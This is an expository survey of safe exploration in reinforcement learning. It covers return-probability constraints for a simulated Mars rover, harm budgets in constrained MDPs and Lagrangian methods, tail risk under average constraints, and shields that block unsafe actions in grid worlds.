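Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether δ-safe policies exist is NP-hard in general. They do this by showing that a fast method for this problem would also solve 3SAT, a standard problem in logic, quickly. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses with three terms each, such as "*u* or *v* or not *w*", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. A fast method for 3SAT would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

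The proof turns a 3SAT formula into a map. The agent starts at its home state, D, and can step from there to a state S. The way back from S leads through one group of three states for each clause, with one state per term. The agent can move on from a state only if its term is true. It doesn't know the values of the variables and considers every combination equally likely. To get home, it must pass through a true term in every group, and each variable has the same value wherever it appears. The agent therefore has some chance of getting home from S exactly when the formula has a solution. A fast method for deciding whether the agent has any chance of returning from S would therefore also give a fast method for solving 3SAT.

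The proof does not establish that every method must be slow, because whether NP-hard problems have fast methods is still an open question (P versus NP). It also concerns the worst case, with safety levels far below any that a user would choose. For a formula with twenty variables and one solution, the chance of return is about one in a million. An agent that stays at D is trivially safe, so the construction shows only that it is hard to check a policy that leaves D.

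The problem is hard because the agent doesn't know where its moves lead. In a 2011 version of the work, Moldovan and Abbeel explain that once the agent knows the transition probabilities, the problem becomes an ordinary linear program, which computers solve efficiently.

### A stricter test that a computer can handle

Moldovan and Abbeel get around the hardness result by using a lower bound on the chance of return. If the lower bound is at least δ, the policy is safe. However, the agent also rejects some safe policies because their lower bounds fall below δ.

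The bound uses the average model, which is misleading on its own, but adds a penalty for every move whose result the agent cannot predict. Let *P*(*s*′) be the unknown probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to *s*′, and let *p*(*s*′) be its average under the belief. The penalty is

*c*(*s*, *a*) = Σ E[min(0, *P*(*s*′) − *p*(*s*′))],

where the sum runs over all possible next states. It is 0 if the agent knows the transition probabilities and negative otherwise. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that, for any quantity that always lies between 0 and 1, such as a chance of return, the average model with these penalties never gives a higher value than the true average over worlds.

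At each step, the algorithm then does the following.

1. It updates the belief with what the agent has just observed and takes the agent's current position as home.
2. It finds the best return policy by solving an ordinary MDP with a reward of 1 for reaching home and the penalties *c* along the way. This gives every state a lower bound *v*(*s*) on the chance of return.
3. It finds the outbound policy with the highest expected reward, including a bonus for exploring, among those for which the expected value of Σ γᵗ[(1 − γ)*v*(*s*ₜ) + γ*c*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)] is at least δ. The factor γᵗ(1 − γ) is the probability that the recall comes at step *t*.
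4. The agent takes one action, and the process starts again.

The method is practical because it separates the return problem from the outbound problem. The return policy does not depend on the outbound policy, so the algorithm can compute it first and treat *v* as a fixed number for each state. Moldovan and Abbeel solved both problems as linear programs, with the occupancy measure as the unknown.

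The outbound policies usually chose actions partly at random, and following them sometimes made the agent wander aimlessly. The agent therefore takes the action with the best safety value among those to which the policy gives a nonzero probability. The method works with any exploration algorithm that rewards visiting unfamiliar places, including R-max.

Home moves with the agent, so each new plan starts with the full allowance for risk. These small risks can add up over thousands of steps, so a level of 0.98 does not guarantee a 98% chance of returning to the original starting point.

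### A worked example with heights from 1 to 5

Moldovan and Abbeel tried the algorithm on the grids with heights described earlier, where the agent can drop any distance but climb only one level at a time. Each unseen cell is equally likely to have any of the five heights, independently of the others. On entering a cell, the agent sees the exact heights of all the cells around it.

In one layout, the agent could see much more of the map by moving east, but it would then have to return through an unseen cell south of the start. One of that cell's five possible heights would block the way back, so moving east is safe with probability 0.8. (An agent at height 3, for example, can enter a cell of height 1, 2, 3 or 4 but not 5.) An agent with δ = 1 does not move east, although the exploration bonus there is much larger.

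One would expect an agent with δ = 0.8 to go. According to Moldovan and Abbeel, however, the agent moves east only if δ is 0.6 or lower, and the penalty explains why. The uncertain move either works or leaves the agent where it is. The penalty formula gives −0.8 × 0.2 for each of these two results, or −0.32 in total. In the average model, the agent gets through with probability 0.8 and otherwise tries again, so the lower bound *v* satisfies

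*v* = −0.32 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.2*v*,

which gives *v* = 0.6. Without the penalty, the same equation gives *v* = 1, which is the mistake with the locked gate: a cell that is too high on the first attempt will still be too high on the tenth. The penalty corrects this mistake but counts the 0.2 risk of failure twice. Moldovan and Abbeel note that in these grids the correction is twice as large as it needs to be. A user who would accept a 20% risk in this layout thus has to set the level as though accepting 40%.

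The moves the agent may make also change as it sees more of the map. In another layout, it first refused to move south-east because it knew of no way back, then made the move after it had seen the rest of the map and found one. An R-max agent with the same exploration bonus went ahead without waiting. Its second move turned out to be safe, but its third left it stuck.

### The simulated Mars rover

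The larger test used terrain data for a 2-by-1-kilometre area of Mars, which Moldovan and Abbeel divided into 5,000 cells of 20 by 20 metres. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45° but climb only 5°, so the map had many one-way moves. The rover began with a rough height map made from orbit and could measure heights around it, more accurately at close range. Each run lasted 15,000 steps.

Moldovan and Abbeel measured exploration by how much the entropy of the rover's height map fell. Entropy measures uncertainty, so a larger fall means the rover learned more.

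| Safety level | Fall in entropy | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.86 ± 1.47 seconds |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.94 ± 7.14 seconds |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.57 ± 3.19 seconds |
| No constraint | 3,214 | 1.62 ± 0.26 seconds |

Even at the most cautious of these levels, the rover learned 2.4 times as much as it did without a constraint, and at a level of 0.70 it learned 11 times as much. A level of 1 was impossible because the rover could never be certain of the heights. Planning took three to seven times as long with the constraint. The extra time would hardly have mattered for the rover Moldovan and Abbeel had in mind, which needed about 15 minutes to drive the 20 metres across a cell.

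These results are stronger evidence that the constraint can help exploration than that the rover met the safety levels. They come from one area, with a single entropy figure for each setting. Moldovan and Abbeel report how much the rover learned but not how often a constrained rover lost its way back, so readers can't check from these figures whether a level of 0.70 led to a loss rate near 30%.

### Why the constraint increased exploration

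Restricting where the rover may go need not reduce what it learns. The unconstrained rover learned little because it soon drove into a crater and spent the rest of its 15,000 steps there. R-max and similar algorithms explore efficiently only in ergodic worlds, where visiting an unfamiliar place never prevents the agent from visiting others later. A return constraint keeps the agent in a part of the world where this is true. Moldovan and Abbeel wrote in 2011 that the efficiency guarantees then apply to the region from which the agent can return, and that the agent will eventually explore all of that region.

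Less caution therefore does not always lead to more exploration. Lowering the level from 0.98 to 0.70 gave the rover more ground to explore, but without any constraint it learned less than half as much as it did at 0.98. The level at which this rover would have learned most must be below 0.98, but three settings are too few to locate it.

Moldovan and Abbeel also tested random grids with some of the cells turned into walls. Adding the safety constraint again increased the share of the grid that the agent uncovered. The number of experiments ranged from 1,000 on grids of 10 by 10 cells to 20 on grids of 40 by 40.

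Physical robots have a similar problem. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review of robots that improve through their own practice, points out that when a robot drops an object or leaves its workspace, it stops learning until a person resets the scene. The review recommends that researchers record these resets alongside the robot's progress, since a robot that seems to learn on its own may depend on them.

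Requiring a likely way back benefits an agent that has more exploring to do. If a robot has to reach a goal only once and nobody needs it back, the rule can forbid a good trip, such as a drive down a bank it cannot climb. Moldovan and Abbeel avoid this problem by assuming that the agent can return from the goal. The rule also doesn't protect the ground, since it allows a robot to drive across a newly sown lawn if it can drive back. If driving out churns up the only route back, the calculated chance of returning is wrong unless the model's states include the damage.

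### Newer work on return and recovery

Methods descended from SafeMDP still require a return path through only cells the agent has classified as safe. Murali and colleagues keep this condition but replace the Gaussian process with an estimate that needs less computation. Their agent found nearly three times as many safe cells as a Gaussian-process method, in a fraction of the computing time and without entering an unsafe cell. Shinde and colleagues allow for random slips and set no limit on how long the return may take.

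A way back may be of little use if it takes too long or costs too much. Moldovan and Abbeel mention that their framework could include a deadline. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) develops the related idea of a budget for undoing an action. It uses models that list an action's possible results without giving probabilities, and calculates two costs. The weak cost is found by taking the lowest-cost successful route back from each possible result, then choosing the highest of those costs. This assumes the worst result of the action but good luck on the way back. The strong cost assumes the worst luck in both.

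Canonaco and colleagues give the example of a program that shops online, where every action costs 1 except returning an item, which costs 10. Putting an item in the cart has a strong cost of 1. Placing an order has a weak cost of 12, because if the item has already shipped, the program has to return it, search again and put it back in the cart. The order's strong cost has no upper limit, since the item may be unavailable each time the program tries to add it. They still count the order as reversible in principle, assuming that a program that keeps trying will eventually see every possible result. That assumption fails for a discontinued product or a permanently locked gate. Canonaco and colleagues suggest that an agent ask a person before taking any action without an acceptable strong cost.

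All of these methods need a model of where moves may lead, but the one in *Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, 2025) does not. For every state and action, the agent keeps a running estimate of how often it has returned to that state within a set number of steps, and it receives a penalty for actions with a low estimate. When a move turns out much worse than expected, a rollback puts the agent back where it was. On a small grid with a cliff, this reduced falls by over 99.8% and raised the average score by 55%.

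Most of the improvement came from the rollback, which isn't available to a real rover that has fallen off a cliff. Another weakness is that the estimate is based on whether the agent did return, not whether it could have, so an agent that always walks straight to its goal will rate every step as irreversible. The agent also has to fall into a pit before it can learn that the pit has no way out. The method therefore suits simulators and software with an undo function better than it suits robots.

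Physical robots sometimes have a separate controller for getting back to a safe position. In a version that Eysenbach and colleagues introduced in 2018, the robot learns this controller along with its task and abandons the task when the controller predicts that the robot could not get back. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with a finished recovery controller, which takes over whenever a walking robot leaves a region around its normal upright posture. The region grows during training. Standard learning methods would treat the controller's actions as the robot's own and learn incorrectly from them. When adjusting the robot's behaviour to earn more reward, SafeExplorer therefore counts only the actions the robot chose. It separately trains the robot to imitate the controller's actions from successful recoveries.

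In simulations with ten training runs for each of three kinds of walking robot, SafeExplorer reduced falls during training by factors of 255, 43 and 21 compared with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, and the robots' final performance was at least as good. How well such a method protects a robot depends on the recovery controller. For the four-legged "Ant" robot, 8.7% of the controller's interventions still ended in a fall, more than 40 times the rate for the robot with the largest reduction in falls. Daneshmand and colleagues aim to minimize falls but do not guarantee any particular chance of recovery. Moldovan and Abbeel's method does guarantee one, but only if the agent's belief about the terrain is accurate.

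## Keeping average harm within a budget

The owner of a robot that crosses a lawn every day may accept a few ruts. A constrained MDP can express this tolerance, which checking that each cell is safe or that the robot can get back cannot. It gives every action a cost as well as a reward, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected total cost stays within a budget.

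A budget suits harm that is unwelcome but tolerable. Avoiding all harm can make a task impossible. If a wall blocked the top row of the two-route grid, a robot that could accept no risk would never leave the start, while one with a budget of 0.1 unsafe entries per run could. A budget also keeps harm separate from reward, so nobody has to decide how many saved moves would justify entering a rut. If the agent knows how its world works, a computer can efficiently find the best policy within the budget by solving a linear program.

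### The linear program

Let *y*(*s*, *a*) be the occupancy of action *a* in cell *s*, without discounting because the run ends at the goal. The program is:

maximise Σ *r*(*s*, *a*) · *y*(*s*, *a*)

subject to

Σₐ *y*(*s*′, *a*) = *b*(*s*′) + Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · *y*(*s*, *a*) for every cell *s*′ except the goal,

*y*(*s*, *a*) ≥ 0,

Σ *c*(*s*, *a*) · *y*(*s*, *a*) ≤ *d*.

The first line is the expected reward. The second balances departures from each cell against arrivals, where *P* gives the probability of each arrival and *b* is 1 for the start and 0 elsewhere. The third rules out negative visits. The last is the budget, where *c* is the cost of each action and *d* is the limit. Without the budget, the program solves an ordinary MDP. When *d* is zero, the budget forbids every costly action, much as Zhang and colleagues' program forbids changes that nobody has allowed.

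The program for the two-route grid has 44 unknowns, one for each direction in each of the eleven cells outside the goal. The policy follows from the occupancies as before.

*Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng and Ratliff, 2020) uses a version for a robot that never stops. In this version, *y* is the share of time spent on each action, so the shares must add up to 1, the term *b* disappears, and the budget limits the average cost per step.

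### Why the best policy may be random

Suppose the budget for the two-route grid is 0.05 unsafe entries per run, and that an unsafe cell does some harm but doesn't stop the robot. A move into either unknown cell then adds 0.05 unsafe entries on average, and every other move adds none. The straight route averages 0.10 unsafe entries, twice the budget, and the detour averages none.

If the robot takes the straight route with probability *x*, it averages 0.10*x* unsafe entries and 8 − 4*x* moves. The budget limits *x* to 0.5, so the best policy is to choose the route by tossing a fair coin at the start, which averages six moves. A robot that had to make the same choice every time would have to take the eight-move detour.

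An ordinary MDP always has a best policy that involves no chance, so the coin is needed here because of the budget, not to help the robot explore. When one route would exceed the harm budget and the other would leave it unused, using the coin to choose between them lets the robot's average harm match the budget exactly.

### Putting a price on harm

A simpler idea is to subtract a fixed penalty λ from the reward for each unit of harm and solve an ordinary MDP. In the two-route grid, the straight route then scores −4 − 0.10λ and the detour −8, which are equal at λ = 40. If λ is lower, the robot always goes straight and averages twice the permitted harm, and if λ is higher, it always takes the detour. At exactly 40, every mixture of the two routes has the same score, so maximizing the score does not favor a fair coin over any other mixture.

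Lagrangian methods adjust the price as they go. With *V* for a policy's expected reward and *C* for its expected cost, they work on the quantity

*V* − λ(*C* − *d*),

which the policy should make as large as possible and the price as small as possible. In practice, the algorithm improves the policy at the current price, then raises the price if the cost is over budget or lowers it if the cost is under. In the grid, the price climbs past 40, the robot switches to the detour, the price falls, and the robot switches back. No single policy along the way is the right one, but their average can be. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, accordingly build each policy by mixing those from many rounds of such updates.

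### Learning the costs while acting

So far the robot has known what each action costs. Zheng and Ratliff's algorithm, C-UCRL, is for an agent that knows where its moves lead but has to learn the rewards and costs by acting. For each action, it averages what it has observed and computes a margin of error,

√(log(*SA*(*m* + 1)π²*t*³/3δ) / 2*N*),

where *S* and *A* are the numbers of states and actions, *m* is the number of budgets, *t* the steps so far, *N* the number of times the agent has tried the action in that state, and δ the accepted probability that the guarantee fails. It adds this margin to the estimated reward and also to the estimated cost, then solves the linear program with both. Optimism about reward draws the agent towards actions it has rarely tried. Caution about cost limits how often it may take them.

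With probability at least 1 − δ, no true average cost ever exceeds its cautious estimate, so a policy that meets the budget on the estimates also meets it in reality. This caution slows learning, with total regret growing roughly as *T*^(3/4) over *T* steps, so halving the average loss per step takes about sixteen times as many steps.

The safety margins are very wide at first. With twelve states, four actions, one budget and δ = 0.1, an action that the agent has tried 100 times in its first 1,000 steps has a margin of about 0.38. If it did harm three of those times, the program uses 0.41 as its average harm instead of the observed 0.03. By these estimates, there may be no policy that fits the budget at this stage. C-UCRL therefore needs a baseline policy already known to be within the budget, and it returns to this policy at the start of every episode. The baseline must also try every action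 in every state occasionally. This is a demanding requirement, because somebody must know in advance how to visit the dangerous states at an acceptable rate.

Zheng and Ratliff tested C-UCRL on a few small problems. In one with three states, the agent could stay put and receive no reward or harm, or move on and receive random amounts of both, with a harm budget of 0.2 per step. They compared it with an algorithm that used a fixed penalty for each unit of harm. With a penalty of 1.9, that algorithm exceeded the budget, and with 2.1 it learned to stay in one state forever. C-UCRL approached the best randomized policy while staying within the budget.

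The first grid world used to test C-UCRL was a crude model of a rover on Mars. Moves sometimes went astray, and steep cells had higher costs on average. The agent earned a reward of 1 each time it reached the destination, then returned to the origin. The budget limited how often it stepped onto steep ground, and the best policy divided its trips between a fast, steep route and a gentler one. C-UCRL converged to this mixture. The fixed-price algorithm learned to use only one of the routes, so it either broke the budget or lost a good deal of reward. On a larger grid, a high enough price kept the fixed-price algorithm within the budget, but its regret was again much higher than C-UCRL's.

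These illustrative problems were designed to have randomized solutions, and the baseline in the first grid already used both routes equally. They confirm that the method works as the theory predicts, but provide little evidence about harder problems. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) later removed the assumption that the agent knows where its moves lead. On a modified form of the three-state problem, its algorithm, DOPE+, ran for 200,000 episodes of 30 steps without using a policy whose expected cost exceeded the budget. It still required a safe baseline policy whose expected cost was known.

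### Two navigation tasks from 2023

An agent can also stay within its budget by failing at its task. Bossens (2023), in *Robust Lagrangian and Adversarial Policy Gradient for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, observed this in agents whose moves work differently after training. Each agent had to cross a five-by-five grid from one corner to the opposite one. Some methods trained the agent from the first episode against the worst pattern of moves still consistent with the data. Bossens's own "adversarial" method began with the most likely pattern and gradually made it worse.

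In the first task, six grey cells cost 1 each, the budget was 3 (a caption in the paper gives 4), and episodes lasted up to 200 steps. In the second task, seven grey cells cost 0.1 each and four red cells cost 1 each, the budget was 0.4, and episodes lasted up to 100 steps. Each method had 20 training runs of 5,000 episodes. The scores below are the reward minus 500 times any excess over the budget, so higher is better.

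| Method | Task 1, varied slipping | Task 1, random errors | Task 2, varied slipping | Task 2, worst-case slips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No budget | −9,443.7 | −8,686.0 | −512.4 | −2,395.5 |
| Budget, no worst case | −133.6 | −123.5 | −259.1 | −1,681.6 |
| Worst case for reward | −4,825.8 | −4,751.3 | −275.7 | −1,825.0 |
| Worst case for cost | −200.0 | −735.3 | −30.6 | −1,259.3 |
| Worst case for both | −190.5 | −273.9 | −316.8 | −1,451.0 |
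| Adversarial | −76.7 | −71.9 | −48.1 | −1,437.2 |

The −200.0 in the first column came from agents that kept off the grey cells and never found the goal. By this measure they did far better than agents with no budget, although neither would be much use to an owner. Training against the worst case for harm gave the best scores in the second task, where limiting harm was harder than finding the goal. But with worst-case slips, every method scored below −1,200, which is hard to explain unless they all went far over budget.

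Bossens studied whether the finished policy was safe and let the agents make their mistakes in simulation, so the results are evidence about policies under a budget, not about safe exploration.

### Limiting the chance of disaster

Measuring average harm makes less sense if the first unsafe cell wrecks the robot. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Stochastic Stopping Time* (Mazumdar, Wisniewski and Bujorianu, 2024) instead limits the probability that the agent meets an unsafe state before it reaches the goal. The run stops when the agent reaches either one.

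This fits into the same linear program. An action's cost is now the probability that it leads straight into an unsafe state, and the budget is the permitted probability *p*. A run can contain at most one unsafe entry, so the expected number of unsafe entries equals the probability of one. In the two-route grid, the straight route's expected cost is now 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0975 instead of 0.10, because a robot wrecked in column 2 never reaches column 4. With *p* = 0.05, the robot may go straight about 51% of the time.

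Mazumdar and colleagues' example has three ordinary states, one unsafe state and one goal, with a risk limit of *p* = 0.5. In state 3 the agent can take a path that always reaches the goal for a reward of 1, or take a dangerous action that earns 4 but has an 80% chance of leading to the unsafe state. The best policy always takes the dangerous action in state 3 and randomises in state 1, so that it reaches state 3 in 62.5% of runs. The overall risk is 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5, exactly the limit. This policy earns 3.97 on average, while the best policy with no risk earns 2.18. Maximising reward under a risk limit means using the permitted risk wherever it increases reward, so a designer who picks a generous limit in the hope that the agent will rarely need it is likely to be disappointed.

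Mazumdar and colleagues also explain how to build a baseline policy. If the agent knows one safe action for each state next to danger, and each run lasts at most *T* steps, it can take the safe action with probability 1 − *p*/*T* and choose randomly among the others the rest of the time. The risk is then at most *p*/*T* per step and *p* per run. For *p* = 0.5 and *T* = 5, the agent takes the safe action 90% of the time. It follows this baseline until its estimates are good enough for the linear program to have a solution.

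### Learning with few violations or none

Yu and colleagues distinguish several meanings of "within the budget" while the agent is still learning, based on how violations are added up. Suppose the budget is 0.05 and a robot in the two-route grid takes the straight route in one run and the detour in the next. The first policy is over the budget by 0.05 and the second is under it by 0.05, so the *cumulative* violation is zero. A Lagrangian method that keeps switching between the two can therefore have no cumulative violation, even though some of its policies exceed the budget. The *hard* violation counts only the excess, so it is 0.05. The strictest standard, *zero violation*, requires every policy the agent tries to be within the budget.

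Liu and colleagues calculated how the number of learning episodes needed depends on how strictly the final policy must keep to the budget. If the policy may exceed the budget by a small amount ε, the number grows as *SAH*³/ε², where *H* is the number of steps per episode. This is no worse than learning without a budget. If the policy may not exceed the budget at all, the number grows as *SAH*⁵/(ε²ζ²), where ζ is the gap between the budget and the lowest expected cost that any policy can achieve. In the two-route grid, *H* is 8 and ζ is 0.05, so the second expression is 25,600 times the first. The formulas leave out constants and logarithms, so this ratio is only a rough guide, but it shows why learning under a tight budget is hard. Both results apply to the final policy.

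Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, require zero violation in every episode, including the first. Their agent starts with a known policy whose expected cost is below the budget. Before each episode it picks an exploratory policy, calculates a cautious upper bound *w* on that policy's expected cost, and tosses a weighted coin. If *w* is over the budget *d*, the agent falls back on the known policy with probability

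(*w* − *d*)/(*w* − β),

where β is an upper bound on the known policy's cost. In the two-route grid the known policy is the detour, so β is 0. If the robot knew nothing about the two unknown cells, *w* would be 2 and it would try the straight route in 2.5% of runs. As evidence brought *w* down to 0.10, that share would rise to one half, the same as in the linear program.

The agent can experiment more when its known policy is further below the budget. Let *m* be that policy's margin and *M* the largest margin any policy has. Zuo and Stradi's algorithm first searches for a policy with a margin of at least *M*/2, staying within the budget as it does so, and then uses it as the fallback. Its regret over *T* episodes grows as √*T*/*M* + 1/(*mM*), ignoring logarithmic factors. They also prove that no algorithm that always stays within the budget can do better in general, so some extra regret is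 unavoidable when the known policy is only just within the budget.

These guarantees again assume that the agent returns to the start after each episode, which a lone rover can't rely on. Zuo and Stradi also assume that each episode's costs are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. Both assumptions suit a fleet of replaceable robots, or a mower whose ruts grow over by the next day.

### What an average leaves out

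Average harm can differ greatly from the harm in any single run. Suppose a robot crosses the same two-route grid on 100 days, tosses its coin each morning and doesn't learn from the results. Its expected number of unsafe entries is 5, which the budget permits. But with probability 0.9025 both cells are safe and it does no harm, while if one of them is unsafe it does harm about 50 times. Also, whenever the coin comes up "right", the robot sets out on a route that its owner would have rejected as a fixed plan. Zuo and Stradi's guarantee has the same limitation, because it applies before the coin toss.

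*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that "with high probability" in its theorem means the agent will very probably choose only policies whose *expected* cost is within the budget. Even with this guarantee, an individual run can go over the budget.

In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) give the example of a policy that does no harm in 90 runs and 100 units of harm in each of the other ten. Its average of 10 is within a budget of 25, but one run in ten does harm equal to four times the budget. They also tested five standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks with the same budget. In the worst 10% of episodes, harm averaged between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget.

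That range overstates the case against averages, because eight of the nine combinations of algorithm and task also exceeded the average budget. The ninth is a clearer example. It stayed within the budget, with an average cost of 19, but its worst tenth averaged 139. In another task, a policy had an average cost of 8, but its worst tenth averaged 76.

Stricter training did not solve the problem. Tetteh and Fleming tried four kinds of tighter constraint, some aimed directly at the worst episodes. On the navigation task they examined most closely, the agents almost stopped earning reward before their worst episodes came within the budget. In simulated running tasks with a speed limit, several methods kept the worst episodes within the budget and still earned reward. Most of the main results come from three training runs per method, so the difference between the two kinds of task is better established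 than the reason for it.

If harm is measured by counting unsafe entries, a small enough budget also limits the risk of a single run. The probability of at least one entry can't exceed the expected number, so a budget of 0.05 keeps that probability at or below 5%. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this idea to turn an average limit into a limit on the probability of ever being in an unsafe state. But a low risk doesn't guarantee a low average. A robot with a 1% chance of getting stuck in an unsafe cell for 50 steps averages 0.5 unsafe steps per run, which exceeds a budget of 0.05 even though its risk is well under 5%.

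A budget also doesn't specify when the agent may cause harm. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a policy can meet its budget and still take isolated unsafe actions. Its method uses the remaining budget and time to calculate how much harm the next action may cause, and replaces any action that would cause more. This makes the method similar to a shield.

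## Blocking risky moves with a shield

A shield checks each move instead of limiting average harm. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) proposed letting an agent learn freely and blocking only the actions after which its safety could not be guaranteed.

The argument for a shield is that safety is often much simpler to specify than good performance. A self-driving car has to learn its passenger's taste for speed and comfort, because nobody can write all of it down. The rule against driving through a red light is short, and a learner shouldn't have to discover it by breaking it. If a separate shield enforces such rules, engineers can check it on its own, whatever learning algorithm they attach to it. The shield also protects the learner from the first episode, when it knows nothing.

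A shield blocks any move that might lead to a state from which the agent can no longer be sure of avoiding harm, even if that state is harmless in itself. For example, a car heading for a cliff must brake well before the edge, so a shield that intervened only in the last metre would be useless.

### Working backwards from the unsafe cells

A small grid with two slippery cells shows how to compute a shield.

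| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | safe | safe | safe |
| Row 2 | start | upper ice | goal |
| Row 3 | safe | lower ice | safe |
| Row 4 | safe | pit | safe |

On firm ground, the robot always reaches the cell it intends to. On ice, a move succeeds with probability 0.9, and otherwise the robot slides one cell down. Falling into the pit wrecks the robot. The straight route to the goal takes two moves and crosses the upper ice, while the detour through row 1 takes four.

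Alshiekh and colleagues treat the problem as a game between the agent and its environment, in which the agent picks an action and the worst possible result follows.

1. Mark every unsafe cell, which here means the pit.
2. Mark any other cell where every action might lead to a marked cell. The lower ice qualifies, because any move there could end in a slide into the pit.
3. Repeat until no new cell qualifies. The upper ice is next, because any move there could end on the lower ice. After that the process stops, since a robot on firm ground can always choose a move that keeps it there.

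The shield blocks every move that might end in a marked cell. At the start it blocks "right", so the robot takes the detour.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that an agent with such a shield never breaks the safety rule, provided the shield's model includes everything that might happen in the real world. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks a move only if, in some world consistent with the model, that move creates a risk that no later action can remove.

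The shield's model can be quite coarse. In one of the paper's examples, a 100-litre water tank must not overflow. An open valve lets in between one and two litres per second and has to stay open for at least three seconds. The shield prevents the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds could add six litres. The shield needs only the range of possible flows. According to the paper, the method's main downside is that somebody must supply some model of which actions are dangerous.

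A shield can act before the agent's decision, by giving it a list of permitted actions, or after the decision, by replacing an unsafe choice with a safe one. The second kind can protect an already trained agent that was never designed for a shield. But an agent trained with this kind of shield may keep choosing unsafe actions because it never experiences their consequences, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

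In the 2017 tests, a robot had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order on grids of 9 by 9 and 15 by 9 cells. It had to avoid hitting a wall or another moving agent, and on the smaller grid it was not allowed to stay on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. Computing the shields took two seconds or less. Only robots without a shield had episodes with negative scores, and the shielded robots tended to learn faster. Some shielded robots ranked three actions at each step, and the shield carried out the highest-ranked safe one. On the larger grid, only a robot that ranked three actions and received no penalty for blocked choices found the best path. The shields came from exact models of the grids, so these tests provide little evidence about what happens when the model is wrong.

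### Allowing a small risk

In the ice grid, this shield blocks the straight route even though the robot would very probably cross it unharmed. A probabilistic shield instead blocks an action only if its risk exceeds a threshold.

Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of taking action *a* in state *s* as

risk(*s*, *a*) = Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · *m*(*s*′),

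where *m*(*s*′) is the lowest probability of later reaching an unsafe state that any policy can achieve from *s*′. The formula assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible after the move in question. For the ice grid it gives these values.

| Robot's position | Action | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Start | right | 0.01 |
| Upper ice | left, right or up | 0.01 |
| Upper ice | down | 0.10 |
| Lower ice | left or right | 0.10 |
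| Lower ice | up | 0.109 |
| Lower ice | down | 1 |

The risk of moving right from the start is 0.01 because the robot would have to slide twice in a row to reach the pit. With a threshold of 0.05, the shield allows the straight route but blocks the action of moving down from the upper ice.

If the robot slides onto the lower ice, none of its actions meets the threshold. Blocking them all would leave it unable to act, so Pranger and Könighofer's shield permits the actions with the lowest risk, in this case left and right. A robot that slips into a dangerous position may therefore have to take a larger risk than the threshold normally allows to get out.

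To save computing time, a shield may check only a fixed number of moves ahead, called its horizon. In the ice grid, the pit is at least three moves from the start (one onto the ice and two slides), so a shield with a horizon of two moves calculates a risk of zero and lets the robot onto the ice whatever the threshold. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018), an early paper on the method, used a horizon of ten steps in tests that included the arcade game Pac-Man.

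Pranger and Könighofer tested probabilistic shields in an extension of MiniGrid, a library of grid worlds. In one grid, an agent had to reach a goal near lava by crossing tilted, slippery tiles, where it slipped north or south with probability 0.1. It earned 1 for reaching the goal and lost 1 for slipping into the lava. They trained agents with a shield threshold of 0.01, with a threshold of 0.001, and without a shield, five times each. The shields kept the agent away from the lava, at a distance that depended on the threshold. Shielded agents soon earned high rewards with few accidents. The unshielded agent also learned to earn a reasonable reward, but it fell into the lava throughout training.

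In a second grid, an opponent patrolled a fixed route and the shield's threshold was zero. The shield's model assumed that the opponent would always make the worst possible move. With the shield, the agent quickly learned to reach the goal while avoiding capture, whereas without it the agent never learned to avoid the opponent effectively. These results show what a shield can do with a correct model. The software generates this model directly from the description of the grid, so the two match automatically. This isn't possible for real terrain, such as a hillside.

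### Limiting the risk of a whole run

A shield that applies a threshold to each action does not limit the total risk of a run. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) tested such a shield in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, on a 13-by-8 grid where a drone makes deliveries. The agent was trained only for reward, and the limit on the risk of the run was 0.2. The shield blocked no actions, and the risk was 0.24.

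They also prove that no shield of the usual design can both guarantee a limit of this sort and permit every safe policy. Suppose a robot has an equal chance of being sent to a left or a right fork. At each fork it can take a safe road or a shortcut that is certain to wreck it, and the probability of a wreck during the run may not exceed 0.5. A policy that takes the shortcut at only one fork is within the limit, but a policy that takes it at both always wrecks the robot. If the robot picks the shortcut at the left fork, it could be following a policy that takes only that shortcut or one that takes both, because the two differ only at the right fork. So the shield must either block a safe policy or let an unsafe one through.

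Heck and colleagues respond with a shield that starts strict and loosens. During the first run, it allows only the safest actions and records the ones the agent tried to take. After each run, it adds a recorded choice to the permitted actions if even the most dangerous policy this would allow stays within the limit. At the forks, the shield comes to permit the first shortcut the robot tries to take but never the other.

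The shield must wait until a run ends before loosening its restrictions. If it changed its permissions during a run, it would allow the left shortcut on runs where the robot went left and the right shortcut on runs where it went right, wrecking the robot every time.

They compared this shield with two older kinds in a slippery corridor of 5 by 3 cells with a pit. Without a shield, an agent trained only for reward fell into the pit with probability 0.125.

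| Shield | Limit 0.1: risk | Limit 0.1: choices allowed | Limit 0.2: risk | Limit 0.2: choices allowed |
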